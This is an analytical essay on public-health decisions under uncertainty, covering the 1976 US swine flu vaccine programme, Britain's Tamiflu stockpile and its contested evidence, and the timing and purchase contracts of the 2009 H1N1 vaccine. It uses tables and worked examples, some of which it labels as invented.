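The plan assumed one dose for each person. Field trials began on 21 April and showed that, in people under 18, a single dose of vaccine made from whole virus particles gave protection but often caused sore arms or fever. A single dose of the gentler "split" vaccine, made from broken-up particles, did not protect them. Several scientists had asked in March for the trials to test two doses, but the organisers did not do so until a second round, which showed in November that two doses of split vaccine worked. By then there was enough for only one child in twelve, although children had been the main spreaders of earlier pandemics.

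The other problem was legal liability. In 1974, a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who caught polio after vaccination, because the manufacturer had not adequately warned of the risk. Vaccine companies wanted the government to take over such liability. The health department tried to satisfy them through the wording of its contracts, but nobody there spoke to the insurers. As early as April, an insurer had told Merck, one of the manufacturers, that covering the vaccine was hardly feasible at any price. Insurers worried less about large awards than about the cost of answering huge numbers of baseless claims, which they could not estimate.

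On 25 June, the insurers' trade association told officials that its members would not cover the manufacturers. The companies kept making vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it. Congress showed little sympathy for a bill to move liability to the federal government until early August, when a lung disease of unknown cause killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. CDC soon ruled out influenza, but the scare had already increased support for the bill. Ford signed it on 12 August, making the federal government the defendant in any claim over the vaccine. The law took effect on 1 October, so nobody received the vaccine before then.

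### Eleven weeks of vaccination

More than a million people were vaccinated in the first ten days. On 11 October, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die each day, so some would die soon after vaccination by coincidence. The number of people vaccinated each week still rose, to 6.4 million in the second week of November, before falling to 2.3 million a month later.

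Between 40 and 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, about twice the previous record for one flu season. Coverage varied widely, with Delaware vaccinating around 80% of its adults and New York City only about 10%. Health officials in New York had doubted the threat from the start, so they in effect staged the programme on their own by accepting the federal money, writing a plan and holding back until they saw signs of a pandemic.

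In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, in recently vaccinated people. CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found more cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. By January, CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely. About one vaccinated person in 105,000 developed it, and about one in 2 million died. At those rates, there would be about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million vaccinated people, roughly ten in eleven of them beyond what would be expected without vaccination. Sencer and Millar accepted that there appeared to be an excess but still considered the cause unclear.

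The trials were too small to reveal this danger. Kilbourne's *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* describes one with 3,000 participants. If one person in 105,000 develops the syndrome, a trial of that size has about a 3% chance of including even one case. Waiting to see whether the virus was spreading would not have revealed a side effect this rare, because detecting it required widespread use of the vaccine.

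The virus never spread. That autumn, investigators found only one human case, in Concordia, Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

### Would stored vaccine have arrived in time?

Alexander wrote to Sencer after the decision, again urging him to make the vaccine but wait for another outbreak before using it. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the first samples to CDC, said much the same in public and lost friends over it. By June, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, agreed with them. He proposed keeping the vaccine ready and training local volunteers to inject whole neighbourhoods within a day or two. Britain had already chosen a smaller programme, with vaccine for high-risk groups and a modest stockpile.

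Sencer objected that influenza would spread faster than the vaccine could be distributed. His staff had written a short study, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint. It assumed that 160 million people would come forward and that 4,000 jet injectors, the guns used for mass vaccination, would take seven weeks to vaccinate them. Hiring and training staff would add two to four weeks, for a total of 9 to 11. Each person would then need another two weeks to develop immunity. The study compared this schedule with the speed of the last two pandemics.

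| Weeks after scientists first isolated the virus | 1957 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First civilian outbreak in the United States | 3 | 7 |
| Outbreaks in a third of the states | 10 | 12 |
| Peak | 14 | 15 |

The staff correctly concluded that stored vaccine could not stop the first outbreak. They then considered a looser target of making everyone immune before outbreaks reached a third of the states. This allowed 8 to 10 weeks for a campaign that needed 9 to 11. They judged the plan unacceptable because only some small states could be sure of meeting the target.

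However, a vaccination campaign can do some good before it finishes. If injections proceed at a steady rate over seven weeks, the staff's figures give the following results for a pandemic that spreads as fast as the one in 1957.

| Injections begin | Immune by week 10 | Immune by week 14, the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks after the virus is found | 86% | 100% |
| 4 weeks after | 57% | 100% |
| 6 weeks after | 29% | 86% |

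The vaccine did not protect everyone, so "immune" here means only that a person was vaccinated at least two weeks earlier. The last row adds two weeks for confirming the outbreak, which the staff had left out. Even with that delay, most people would have been immune in this sense before the peak. On these estimates, waiting would have led to some avoidable illness and death, but the vaccine would still have been useful.

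But the estimates were optimistic. In its best week, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace 160 million would take 25 weeks. A campaign starting four weeks after the virus appeared would have protected only about a third of them by the peak. This slow pace is the best evidence for Sencer's side. A visible epidemic would probably have brought people to the clinics faster. One sceptical state commissioner claimed he could have covered his state in six weeks, but nobody tested this.

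Slow delivery also weakened Sencer's preferred plan, which was to vaccinate people immediately. If an outbreak had come in August or September, nobody would have been vaccinated and the vaccine would still have been in vats. By mid-December, the plan had given a head start to roughly a quarter of the 160 million. The government had ended up storing vaccine over the summer, but without the bottles, trained volunteers and agreed signal needed to use it.

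Both sides cited the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar point out that widespread outbreaks came months after the first one at an Army camp in April 1918, so the absence of widespread outbreaks in spring 1976 proved little. Alexander concluded from the same delay that the country would probably have time to respond.

### What would have changed the plan

Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer combined decisions that had different deadlines. Ordering the eggs was urgent, but injecting the vaccine was not. If officials had separated the two, they could have reviewed the second decision in the summer, when the Southern Hemisphere's flu season was producing no swine flu. Staging would have saved little money, since three-quarters of the budget went on the vaccine and, according to the staff study, storing it and delaying the campaign for a year would have cost $7–8 million. But it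 would have avoided exposing 40 million people to an unknown side effect when no disease was spreading.

Nobody had set a trigger for using the vaccine or for stopping. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that Alexander's question should have been put to every adviser: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" The lack of an answer mattered on 19 July, when Ford met his health officials during the insurance dispute and asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but officials had only ever called the probability "unknown", so they had no earlier estimate to lower. Ford decided to continue.

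A rough calculation shows how an estimate of the probability of a pandemic could have informed the decision. Vaccinating 160 million people at the death rate CDC later found would kill about 80. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. Suppose that vaccinating before a similar pandemic, instead of after the first warning, would save an extra 6,000 lives. Early vaccination would then save more people than it killed if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1.3%. The committee's private estimates, from 2% to 20%, were all higher than that. At 0.5%, which would have been a reasonable guess by the autumn, early vaccination would kill about 80 people and save 30 on average. The 6,000 is invented, nobody in March knew the vaccine's death rate, and the calculation leaves out about 1,500 cases of paralysis. But it suggests that the March plan was easier to defend than the decision to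 go ahead in October.

The committee had reasoned without such a comparison. Reuel Stallones, one of its members, described a table of four cases: a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a programme. In his table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. That is correct if neither the vaccine nor a false alarm does any harm. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the false alarm had also damaged CDC's reputation, which could make people less willing to believe its next warning.

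Sencer and Millar defended the decision in 2006, though they agreed that it deserved serious debate. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was small compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for injecting it, because stored doses would also have been available if the virus had returned.

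Sencer also disputed the charge that nobody had reviewed the programme, citing reassessments in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that only the December one might count, because the earlier reviewers had no list of assumptions to check. They suggested that Sencer could have protected his plan from a hostile budget office by setting an automatic trigger for vaccination in March, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Under that rule, the vaccine would have stayed in storage.

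## Antiviral drugs stockpiled against H5N1 and used in 2009

The 1976 vaccine worked against one strain of influenza and was of no use once that strain failed to spread. Thirty years later, health ministries were watching another strain, the bird flu virus H5N1, which seldom infected people but killed a large share of those it did infect. By then they could prepare without guessing the strain, because two antiviral drugs, oseltamivir (Roche's Tamiflu) and zanamivir (GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza), act on many kinds of influenza. Britain, Japan and several other countries built up large stocks of these drugs.

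### Why governments bought early

Both drugs block neuraminidase, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus that helps it break free from infected cells. This slows the infection's spread through the body. Antibodies recognise the outer parts of the protein, which change from strain to strain, but the drugs bind to its working part, which hardly changes. A government could therefore buy them without knowing which strain would cause the next pandemic. They are close to a general defence against influenza, but they don't work against other diseases, and a strain could still become resistant to one of them.

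Regulators specify that patients should take antivirals within 48 hours of their first symptoms, so the drugs have to be in the country, and near the patient, before the patient falls ill. A matched vaccine would take at least six months to arrive, which left antivirals as the main medical defence for the first wave.

Governments also had good reason to doubt that they could buy the drugs in quantity once a pandemic had begun. Roche sold Tamiflu under an exclusive licence from Gilead Sciences, which invented the drug, and every government without a stock would have sent Roche orders in the same few weeks. The "fix on failure" approach to the Year 2000 computer problem had the same weakness, because thousands of firms might have needed the same programmers at once. Britain's experience in 2009 only partly supports this doubt, since the country bought enough Tamiflu for another 30% of its population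 during the pandemic. But adding it to the stockpile took from May to November, and a more severe pandemic would have brought many more competing orders.

### The British purchase

*Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a National Audit Office memorandum, gives the fullest account of Britain's purchase. In February 2005, the health secretary agreed to buy enough Tamiflu for 25% of the population, to treat people already ill. The World Health Organization (WHO) had modelled earlier pandemics and put the share of people infected at 25–45%, so the target was at the bottom of that range. Officials thought the matter too urgent for a formal business case.

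In 2008, the Department of Health proposed a package of antivirals, antibiotics and vaccine. It included enough antivirals for 80% of the population, so that doctors could also give them to the households of infected people. The proposal assumed that the drugs would cut hospital admissions and deaths by 40–50%. A Cabinet Office review in 2007 had found no published evidence that they reduced deaths, and very little that they reduced complications or admissions. The government's scientific advisers on pandemic influenza still recommended the 40–50% figure. They inferred it partly from an unpublished analysis of an American insurer's claims, presented at a conference in Malta.

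On these assumptions, the whole package would bring a net benefit of £10.5 billion to £32.4 billion a year in the worst case, depending on how often pandemics came. It would still pay for itself if they came once a century instead of once in 33 years.

The same business case included an argument for a smaller purchase. Raising antiviral coverage from 25% to 50% added little benefit in the worst case and none in milder ones, because the model assumed that doctors would treat the people at highest risk first. The department doubted that doctors could do this, because a new virus might endanger people whom nobody had expected to be vulnerable, and clinics would have trouble turning lower-risk patients away. Officials also wanted the public to know that everyone who fell ill could have treatment.

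| Date | Antiviral coverage of the population |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Ministers set a target of 25% |
| December 2008 | The Treasury approves a target of 80% |
| March 2009 | The stock reaches 50% (35% Tamiflu, 15% Relenza) |
| November 2009 | The stock reaches 80%, as extra cover during the pandemic |
| March 2011 | The department decides to keep 50% |

Between 2006–07 and 2012–13, the department bought just under 40 million units of Tamiflu for £424 million, or roughly £10.60 each. It spent another £136 million on Relenza in case a strain became resistant to Tamiflu, bringing the total to £560 million.

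### What happened to the stock

The 2009 pandemic was mild and came from an H1N1 virus, not H5N1. The stockpiled antivirals could still be used against it, unlike a stock of H5N1 vaccine. In July 2009, the government opened a website and call centres that diagnosed patients and gave each a number to collect the drug locally. A later official review found that, even with this service, many patients had received the drug too late to benefit.

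Patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu between 2009–10 and 2012–13, most of them during the pandemic. Over the same years, the department wrote off 10 million units. About 3.5 million of these were a predictable result of stockpiling a drug that expires. If pandemics come once in 33 years on average, a batch that lasts five years has only about a one in seven chance of being needed before it expires.

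The other 6.5 million units, worth £74 million, had not expired. The department had sent them to the National Health Service (NHS) during the pandemic, and when the unused stock came back, nobody could show that local staff had kept it below 25°C as required. Poor record-keeping thus led to the loss of nearly three times as much of the drug as patients used. This loss resulted from failures in delivery and would have been just as large if the drug had worked perfectly.

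### Whether the drugs prevent deaths

Both sides of the dispute agree that Tamiflu shortens ordinary influenza by up to a day in otherwise healthy adults. A government would be unlikely to spend £424 million for that benefit alone, so the case for the stockpile depends on whether the drug prevents serious illness and death.

The main support for that stronger claim was a 2003 study, sponsored by Roche, that pooled ten trials and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions. Eight of the ten had never been published. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, relied on the study until 2009, when a query from a Japanese doctor drew attention to the unpublished trials. Its reviewers then spent four years trying to obtain the full reports, which Roche agreed to release in April 2013.

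*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is the resulting Cochrane review. One of the reviewers, the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan, summarised its findings for MPs (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014). Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 20 hours but did not reduce hospital admissions or transmission. Patients who took it reported pneumonia one percentage point less often, but the studies that confirmed pneumonia by X-ray found no difference. About one patient in 20 had extra nausea or vomiting, and about one in 100 had a serious psychiatric side effect.

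These trials cannot settle whether Tamiflu prevents deaths, because too few participants died. Heneghan answered that a drug that saves lives should do so through some mechanism, such as preventing pneumonia, and the trials showed none. Sally Davies, the government's chief medical officer, objected that some people in the trials did not have influenza. Including them would make a real effect look smaller but would not remove it. She also argued that evidence from seasonal influenza is a poor guide to a pandemic, in which nobody has immunity.

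Davies relied instead on the records of 29,234 patients from the 2009 pandemic, collected in 78 studies. She told MPs that deaths fell by half among patients treated within 48 hours, and by a fifth among those treated later. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling*, a later model of stockpiling, applies the one-fifth reduction to treatment at any time. The *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*, which reviewed the same records, gives an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.93).

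An odds ratio exaggerates the effect slightly when deaths are common. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* converts it to a relative risk with the formula

RR = OR / (1 − p + p × OR),

where p is the death rate without the drug, about 10% in these hospital patients. The result is 0.81 / 0.981, or about 0.83, which means 17% fewer deaths. The British business case had assumed 40–50%. Only patients treated early came close to that, and the official review had found that many were treated late.

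Even the 17% may be too high, because records of hospital patients can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 220 patients enter hospital and 20 die on the first day, before they can get the drug. Doctors treat half of the remaining 200, and 10 patients in each half die later. The drug did nothing, but the death rate is 10% among the treated and 25% among the untreated (30 of 120), because the untreated include the 20 who died on the first day.

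*Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A* (Wolkewitz and Schumacher, 2016) corrected for this bias in the records of 1,391 British patients from 2009–10. It found no direct effect on the death rate, with a hazard ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no difference. But the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.66, so the data are compatible with substantial benefit or harm. Treated patients left hospital about three days sooner. If the drug caused this, it would free many beds in a pandemic, even without saving lives directly.

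The best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study, *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*. It analyzed the records of 11,073 patients as if they had enrolled in a trial, comparing those treated at the start of their stay with those who were not. About a quarter of the comparison group received the drug later but still counted as untreated, which guards against the bias in the example. The death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower among the treated patients, or about one fewer death for every 56 people treated. Doctors may still have chosen whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The study supports a small benefit for people hospitalized with seasonal influenza, but it did not test the drug in people who take it at home.

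That gap affects how large a stockpile needs to be. If a third of the population fell ill and one in 25 of them needed hospital care, treating only the hospital patients would take enough drug for less than 2% of the population. At the hearing, Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, accepted that a stock for seriously ill patients might be justified, but saw no evidence for buying enough to treat healthy people as well. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a 2016 review, similarly recommended stockpiling for severe cases, and distributing the stock widely so that doctors could use it quickly. The argument for a large stock is that early treatment at home may keep people out of hospital. No trial has shown that, but trials in seasonal influenza were poorly suited to detect it.

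Andrew Dillon, the head of the body that advises the NHS on medicines, told the MPs that a potential catastrophe calls for a different kind of judgement. Richard Bacon, an MP on the committee, replied that a drug that does not work does not start working in a pandemic. Both were partly right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Tamiflu cuts deaths by 17%, and a 70% chance that it does nothing. Giving it to everyone who needs it would save about 250 lives on average in a winter with 5,000 influenza deaths, and about 5,100 in a pandemic with 100,000. The evidence is equally weak in both cases, but the expected benefit is about 20 times larger in the pandemic. When asked about the money, Davies said she would spend it again.

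### The purchase as a real option

*Investment in antiviral drugs* (Attema, Lugnér and Feenstra, 2010) applies the option value of waiting to an antiviral stockpile. In this kind of model, the risk of a pandemic changes as news arrives, and buying now is better than waiting when the yearly chance of a pandemic is above a threshold called the critical hazard rate.

Attema and colleagues' main result concerns risk aversion, the willingness to pay extra to avoid a large loss. In earlier applications of real options, risk aversion was a reason to wait, because an investment such as building a factory exposes a firm to new risk. They found that it favors making a precautionary purchase sooner, because a government without antivirals is already at risk and buying them reduces that risk. They also adapted the model to decision-makers who depart from the standard theory of rational choice, for example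 by weighing losses more heavily than gains.

An example with invented figures shows how this can change the decision. A stockpile costs 200, lasts five years and would save 1,000 if a pandemic came. The estimated chance of a pandemic is 5% a year. Within a year, scientists will learn whether it is 1% or 9%, which are equally likely.

Buying now saves an average of 50 a year for five years, or 250, which leaves 50 after the cost of 200. If the government waits, it has no protection in the first year and then buys only if the chance turns out to be 9%. The stock then saves 90 a year for the remaining four years, or 360, and still has a year of shelf life worth 40 at the end, which leaves 200 after the cost. Since this happens half the time, waiting is worth 100 on average.

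Suppose the government counts each unit of pandemic loss as two units of ordinary spending, because a pandemic would hit everyone at once. The savings then double, while the cost stays the same.

| Net value of each choice | Buy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Government indifferent to risk | 50 | 100 |
| Government that counts pandemic losses double | 300 | 280 |

The first government should wait, even though buying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, while the second should buy now. Risk aversion does not always favor buying early. If the scientists had been about to report a chance of either zero or 10%, the second government would also have done better to wait.

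The example also assumes that a year of waiting reveals the risk. In 2005, nobody knew whether or when the uncertainty about H5N1 would shrink. The uncertainty about the drug was easier to reduce, because Roche already had the trial reports in its files. The American regulator had examined more of the data than its European counterpart and had refused to accept that Tamiflu prevented complications. Britain could reasonably have bought a first stock in 2005 and made the much larger purchase of 2008–09 conditional on seeing the full reports. A buyer spending hundreds of millions of pounds had more influence over Roche than a group of academic reviewers. Instead, the department approved the larger target based on an assumption for which the government's own review had found little evidence.

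### Buying it again

Tamiflu originally had a shelf life of five years, and Relenza has ten, so a government that wants permanent cover must keep replacing its stock. *Buy now, saved later?* (Drake, Chalabi and Coker, 2013) points out that the return on pandemic preparedness comes at an unknown time, which economic studies have often neglected. If pandemics come once in 33 years, a government with a five-year drug pays for its stock between six and seven times for each pandemic. At the average British price, 30 million units cost about £320 million, so cover from one pandemic to the next would cost about £2.1 billion. Roche later extended the shelf life of new Tamiflu to seven years, which cuts that cost by almost 30%, to about £1.5 billion.

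The government can also reconsider the stockpile each time drugs expire. In January 2014, the Public Accounts Committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) criticised the stockpile as based on judgement rather than evidence. The committee wanted the department to review how much coverage it needed before spending £49 million on replacements due in 2013–14, and to consider that the patent's expiry in 2016 would probably bring cheaper terms.

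The government refused. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2014), the department was already exchanging old stock for new under its existing contract, and had to return each batch with more than a month of shelf life left. Stock that missed that deadline would have been a complete loss. This is a fair reason not to stop an exchange halfway through. But unlike the manufacturers' deadline for eggs in 1976, the expiry dates had been known for years. The department could have scheduled a review well before them, and the Cochrane results it would have wanted were only months away.

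Buying in smaller batches would have made such a review easier. If one-seventh of the stock expired each year, officials could let coverage fall gradually while they waited for evidence or cheaper supplies, without having to renew or lose the whole stock at once. They would lose a few percentage points of coverage in each year they held back, a loss that had very little value in the department's own model.

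## The 2009 H1N1 vaccine

When a new influenza virus began to spread in spring 2009, governments that had stockpiled Tamiflu could use it immediately, but none had a vaccine. A vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise the surface proteins of a particular strain, so manufacturers cannot make a matched one until they have the strain. Seasonal vaccines were little help because the 2009 virus differed markedly from the older H1N1 strains they targeted, as UK Parliament's briefing *H1N1 'Swine Flu' Vaccine* (May 2009) pointed out.

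A government can stockpile vaccine against the strain it thinks most likely to cause a pandemic. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), a review commissioned by the UK's four health ministers, explains that such a stockpile protects well if the guess is close and much less well if it is not. The other way to prepare is to shorten the wait for a vaccine matched to the strain that emerges.

### How long a vaccine takes

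Laboratories first combine the new virus with one that grows well in eggs. The resulting seed virus has the surface proteins of the new strain and the fast growth of the other. Manufacturers inject it into eggs, where it multiplies for a few days, and then harvest, kill and purify it. Meanwhile, doctors give volunteers different doses to find out how much vaccine protects them. Antibodies take about three weeks to build up, so even a quick trial lasts about a month. Factories then fill the vials and syringes.

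| Step | Rough usual time |
|---|---|
| Make the seed virus | 3 weeks |
| Check the seed virus | 3 weeks |
| Find the best growing conditions | 3 weeks |
| Grow and purify the first batch | 2 weeks |
| Test the batch | 2 weeks |
| Fill and release | 2 weeks |
| Dose trials and approval | 4 weeks or more, partly overlapping |

Hine puts the total at four to six months from isolating the strain, not counting distribution or the two weeks a vaccinated person takes to become immune. Newer methods have since shortened some of the steps.

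Preparation before 2009 saved some time. From 2004, European regulators allowed companies to seek approval for a "mock-up" vaccine, made by the method planned for a pandemic vaccine but with a flu strain that people had not encountered before. A company could test the method in advance and switch to the real strain when a pandemic came. The US government had paid two manufacturers to refit their factories. According to GAO's *H1N1 Pandemic Lessons*, a review by Congress's auditors, the refitting doubled the two companies' capacity for H1N1 vaccine and let them start on it while they finished the seasonal vaccine.

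Production was still slow. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), one of the largest makers, had the seed virus by 11 June, eight weeks after the first American case. The trade magazine PharmTech reported that the company expected to be making seasonal vaccine until the end of July. Every manufacturer also got low yields from the new virus at first.

### The autumn wave

The United States had a first wave of infections in the spring, a lull in the summer and a larger wave in the autumn. The table, based on GAO's chronology, compares the timing of the second wave and the vaccine's arrival.

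| Date in 2009 | Weeks since first US case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 0 | A laboratory detects the first US case |
| 11 June | 8 | WHO declares a pandemic |
| 15 September | 22 | Regulators approve vaccines from four manufacturers |
| 5 October | 25 | Clinics give the first doses |
| 24–31 October | 27–28 | The wave peaks, with influenza widespread in 48 states |
| 30 November | 33 | Over 61 million doses are available |
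| Late December | 36 | Vaccine is available to everyone who wants it |

The warning time was about 27 weeks, and the lead time for the first doses was about the same, including two weeks for immunity to build. But the lead time for protecting most of the population was at least 38 weeks, and by then the wave had passed.

In July, the US health department forecast 120–160 million doses for October. By the end of that month, it had allocated about 23 million to the states and shipped fewer than 17 million, or 11–14% of the forecast. People queued for hours at clinics that then ran out of vaccine (Moyer, *H1N1*, 2010). Thomas Frieden, CDC's director, told Congress that "we should have been more skeptical" (The Washington Times, 2009).

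Low yields were the main cause, and filling was another bottleneck. The forecasts were also poor because officials relied on manufacturers that reported their progress in different ways. The forecasts became more accurate in November, after the department placed its own staff in the factories and required manufacturers to report in a standard format. A senior CDC official admitted to GAO that the agency had not made clear to the states how uncertain the early figures were.

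The shortage also reduced demand. About half of American adults were willing to be vaccinated when the outbreak began, but only about 23% got the vaccine. In Fulton County, Georgia, officials cancelled school clinics for lack of vaccine, and by the time it arrived, parents had lost interest because the local wave was over.

Meeting the government's target would not have prevented this. Its 2006 plan aimed for enough manufacturing capacity to supply the whole population within six months of a pandemic declaration. Participants in a workshop reported by the National Academies said that production had met the desired time frame. That assessment is generous, since only 61 million doses were ready by the end of November for about 300 million people. But even if production had fully met the target, it would have finished in December, and the wave peaked in October. The planners had measured their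 lead time from the declaration, when the virus had already been spreading for at least eight weeks.

### What the vaccine prevented

In *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010*, CDC researchers Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013) estimated how much illness the American programme prevented. They divided the population into eight groups and calculated the cases prevented week by week. For each group, they multiplied the number of doses given by the chance that a recipient had not already been infected, the chance that the recipient would otherwise fall ill later, and the vaccine's effectiveness. They assumed that protection began two weeks after the final dose. Recorded cases already reflected the vaccine's effect, so they added the prevented cases back and repeated the calculation until the figures agreed.

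The number of cases a vaccine prevents depends heavily on when people receive it. Suppose, using invented figures, that clinics give a million doses of a vaccine that is 62% effective. In late October, perhaps 85% of people have not yet been infected, and 5% of those would fall ill without the vaccine. The doses then prevent 1,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.62, or about 26,000 cases. In August, those shares might be 95% and 18%, and the same doses would prevent about 106,000 cases.

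Borse and colleagues estimated that the programme prevented about 1.03 million cases (range 0.71 to 1.46 million), 6,240 hospital admissions and 315 deaths. The pandemic caused about 61 million cases and 12,500 deaths in the United States, so the vaccine prevented roughly 2% of each. They then modelled the same programme starting earlier, with the same weekly doses.

| Start of vaccination | Cases prevented | Increase |
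|---|---|---|
| 3 October (actual) | 1.03 million | – |
| 1 week earlier | 1.30 million | 27% |
| 2 weeks earlier | 1.63 million | 59% |
| 4 weeks earlier | 2.42 million | 135% |
| 8 weeks earlier | 4.18 million | 306% |

Raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 62% to 85% for most people would have prevented 38% more cases, which is less than the gain from starting two weeks earlier.

Pregnant women were among the first in line for the vaccine and benefited most from it. Preventing one death among them took about 65,000 doses, compared with 281,000 across the population. This supports giving scarce early doses to the people at highest risk.

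The model understates the benefit because it leaves out the infections that vaccinated people did not pass on. But it also assumes that clinics had given about 17.9 million doses by 31 October, when GAO counted only 16.9 million shipped to the states. The weekly figures are interpolated from surveys and may place some vaccinations too early. The vaccine's effectiveness is also uncertain. *Effectiveness of Non-Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A Vaccines*, a study of 6,757 patients in four American communities, estimated it at 56%, with a confidence interval from 23% to 75%.

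A second model, in *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics*, suggests that the October shortage mattered less than when the vaccine arrived. In its simulations, even a much larger supply in October would have had little effect on total infections, while the actual supply two months earlier would have reduced them significantly. The extra October doses would still have protected some of the people who queued without getting one, but most of these people would have become immune around or after the peak of infections.

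### Advance purchase agreements

No country could assume it would get any vaccine. In May 2009, WHO estimated that the world could make about 5 billion doses a year in the best case, according to a briefing note reposted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2009). At two doses each, a full year's production would have covered 2.5 billion people, well under half the world's population.

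Britain had signed advance purchase agreements with GSK and Baxter in July 2007, after a competitive tender. The two companies used different production technologies. The agreements entitled Britain to a share of each company's output once WHO declared Phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale. The government could then buy between 30 million and 132 million doses, and the upper figure was enough to give everyone two. The agreements also gave the manufacturers a reason to invest. Their trade association, the UK Vaccine Industry Group, wrote in its *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* that the agreements had informed companies' decisions about capacity and avoided complex negotiations under intense pressure.

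Phase 6 measured how far a virus had spread between people in different parts of the world, so a mild virus could reach it as easily as a deadly one. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported that critics later accused WHO of having removed severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which WHO denied. On 5 June, six days before the declaration, WHO's emergency committee broadly agreed that future announcements should include information on severity. Governments would then have known more about the danger, but a contract that depended only on the phase would not have changed.

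The trigger was also late. On 8 May, ministers asked their scientific advisers whether to order before the declaration, and the advisers recommended ordering as early as possible. Officials began negotiating a supplementary contract but had not finished when WHO declared the pandemic on 11 June. A lower WHO phase would have been a better trigger for starting production, because weeks mattered. The contracts could have let the government decide the size of the order later, based on severity. The British contracts left the quantity open at first, but the government had to choose it in June, when severity was still uncertain.

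The agreements covered making the vaccine but not giving it to patients. The health department had to negotiate with family doctors during the pandemic and reached a deal for the priority groups only in mid-September. National talks about vaccinating healthy young children failed, so local bodies had to make their own arrangements, and vaccination of this group began in December. Hine recommended a "sleeping contract" with doctors or other providers, agreed in advance and ready to activate.

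### When the pandemic proved mild

On 11 May, British ministers agreed to buy early vaccine for 45% of the population, leaving the rest until WHO declared a pandemic. Three days later, the health secretary told Parliament that he intended to buy enough for everyone. Ministers confirmed this on 17 June. Because yields were low, they later ordered another 30 million doses from GSK as a precaution, bringing its total to 90 million.

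The need for vaccine then fell quickly. Scientists had expected each person to need two doses, but trials in October showed that one was enough for most people. This alone would have left about half of Britain's vaccine unused even if everyone had been vaccinated. By January 2010, cases were falling, and the government's vaccination advisers recommended against extending the programme to other healthy groups. The UK had recorded 457 deaths by mid-March.

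Britain's contracts originally had no break clauses, which would have allowed it to cancel deliveries it no longer needed. Baxter agreed to one when the government placed its order in 2009, but GSK refused. In April 2010, the government and GSK agreed that the company would deliver just under 35 million doses instead of 90 million. England had given about 4.9 million doses to people in priority groups and still held just over 20 million, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. In the United States, a CDC spokesperson said that the public had used 90 million of the 162 million doses produced for it.

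A break clause turns a single large purchase into a staged one. Suppose an order costs 100, and half the vaccine has arrived by the time the government learns how severe the virus is. There is an 80% chance that the virus is mild, in which case the government cancels the rest and pays 10 in compensation. Without the clause, the government always pays 100. With it, the average cost is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, so the clause is worth up to 32 to the government. A manufacturer would want some of that for accepting the risk, and the clause is worth less if the factory has already made most of the vaccine.

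Hine judged the overall British response proportionate and effective. She considered advance purchase agreements valuable but recommended more flexible quantities. She also criticised how ministers had decided on vaccine for everyone. They made the decision before officials had set out the full options, and the scientific advice on coverage dated from 2007 and concerned a stockpile against H5N1. Nobody had asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people would accept the vaccine.

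Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the study of the 1976 programme, chaired WHO's own review committee. The committee cleared WHO of malfeasance in its preliminary report, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). The final report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), kept that finding but criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity and concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

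### Judged in May 2009, and by the outcome

In May 2009, the case for ordering vaccine immediately was strong. Unlike the 1976 virus, which never spread beyond one Army camp, the 2009 virus was already passing between people in several countries. Severity data would take months to collect, the vaccine would take four to six months to make, and an autumn wave was likely. Waiting for better data would have used up the time when the vaccine could do the most good.

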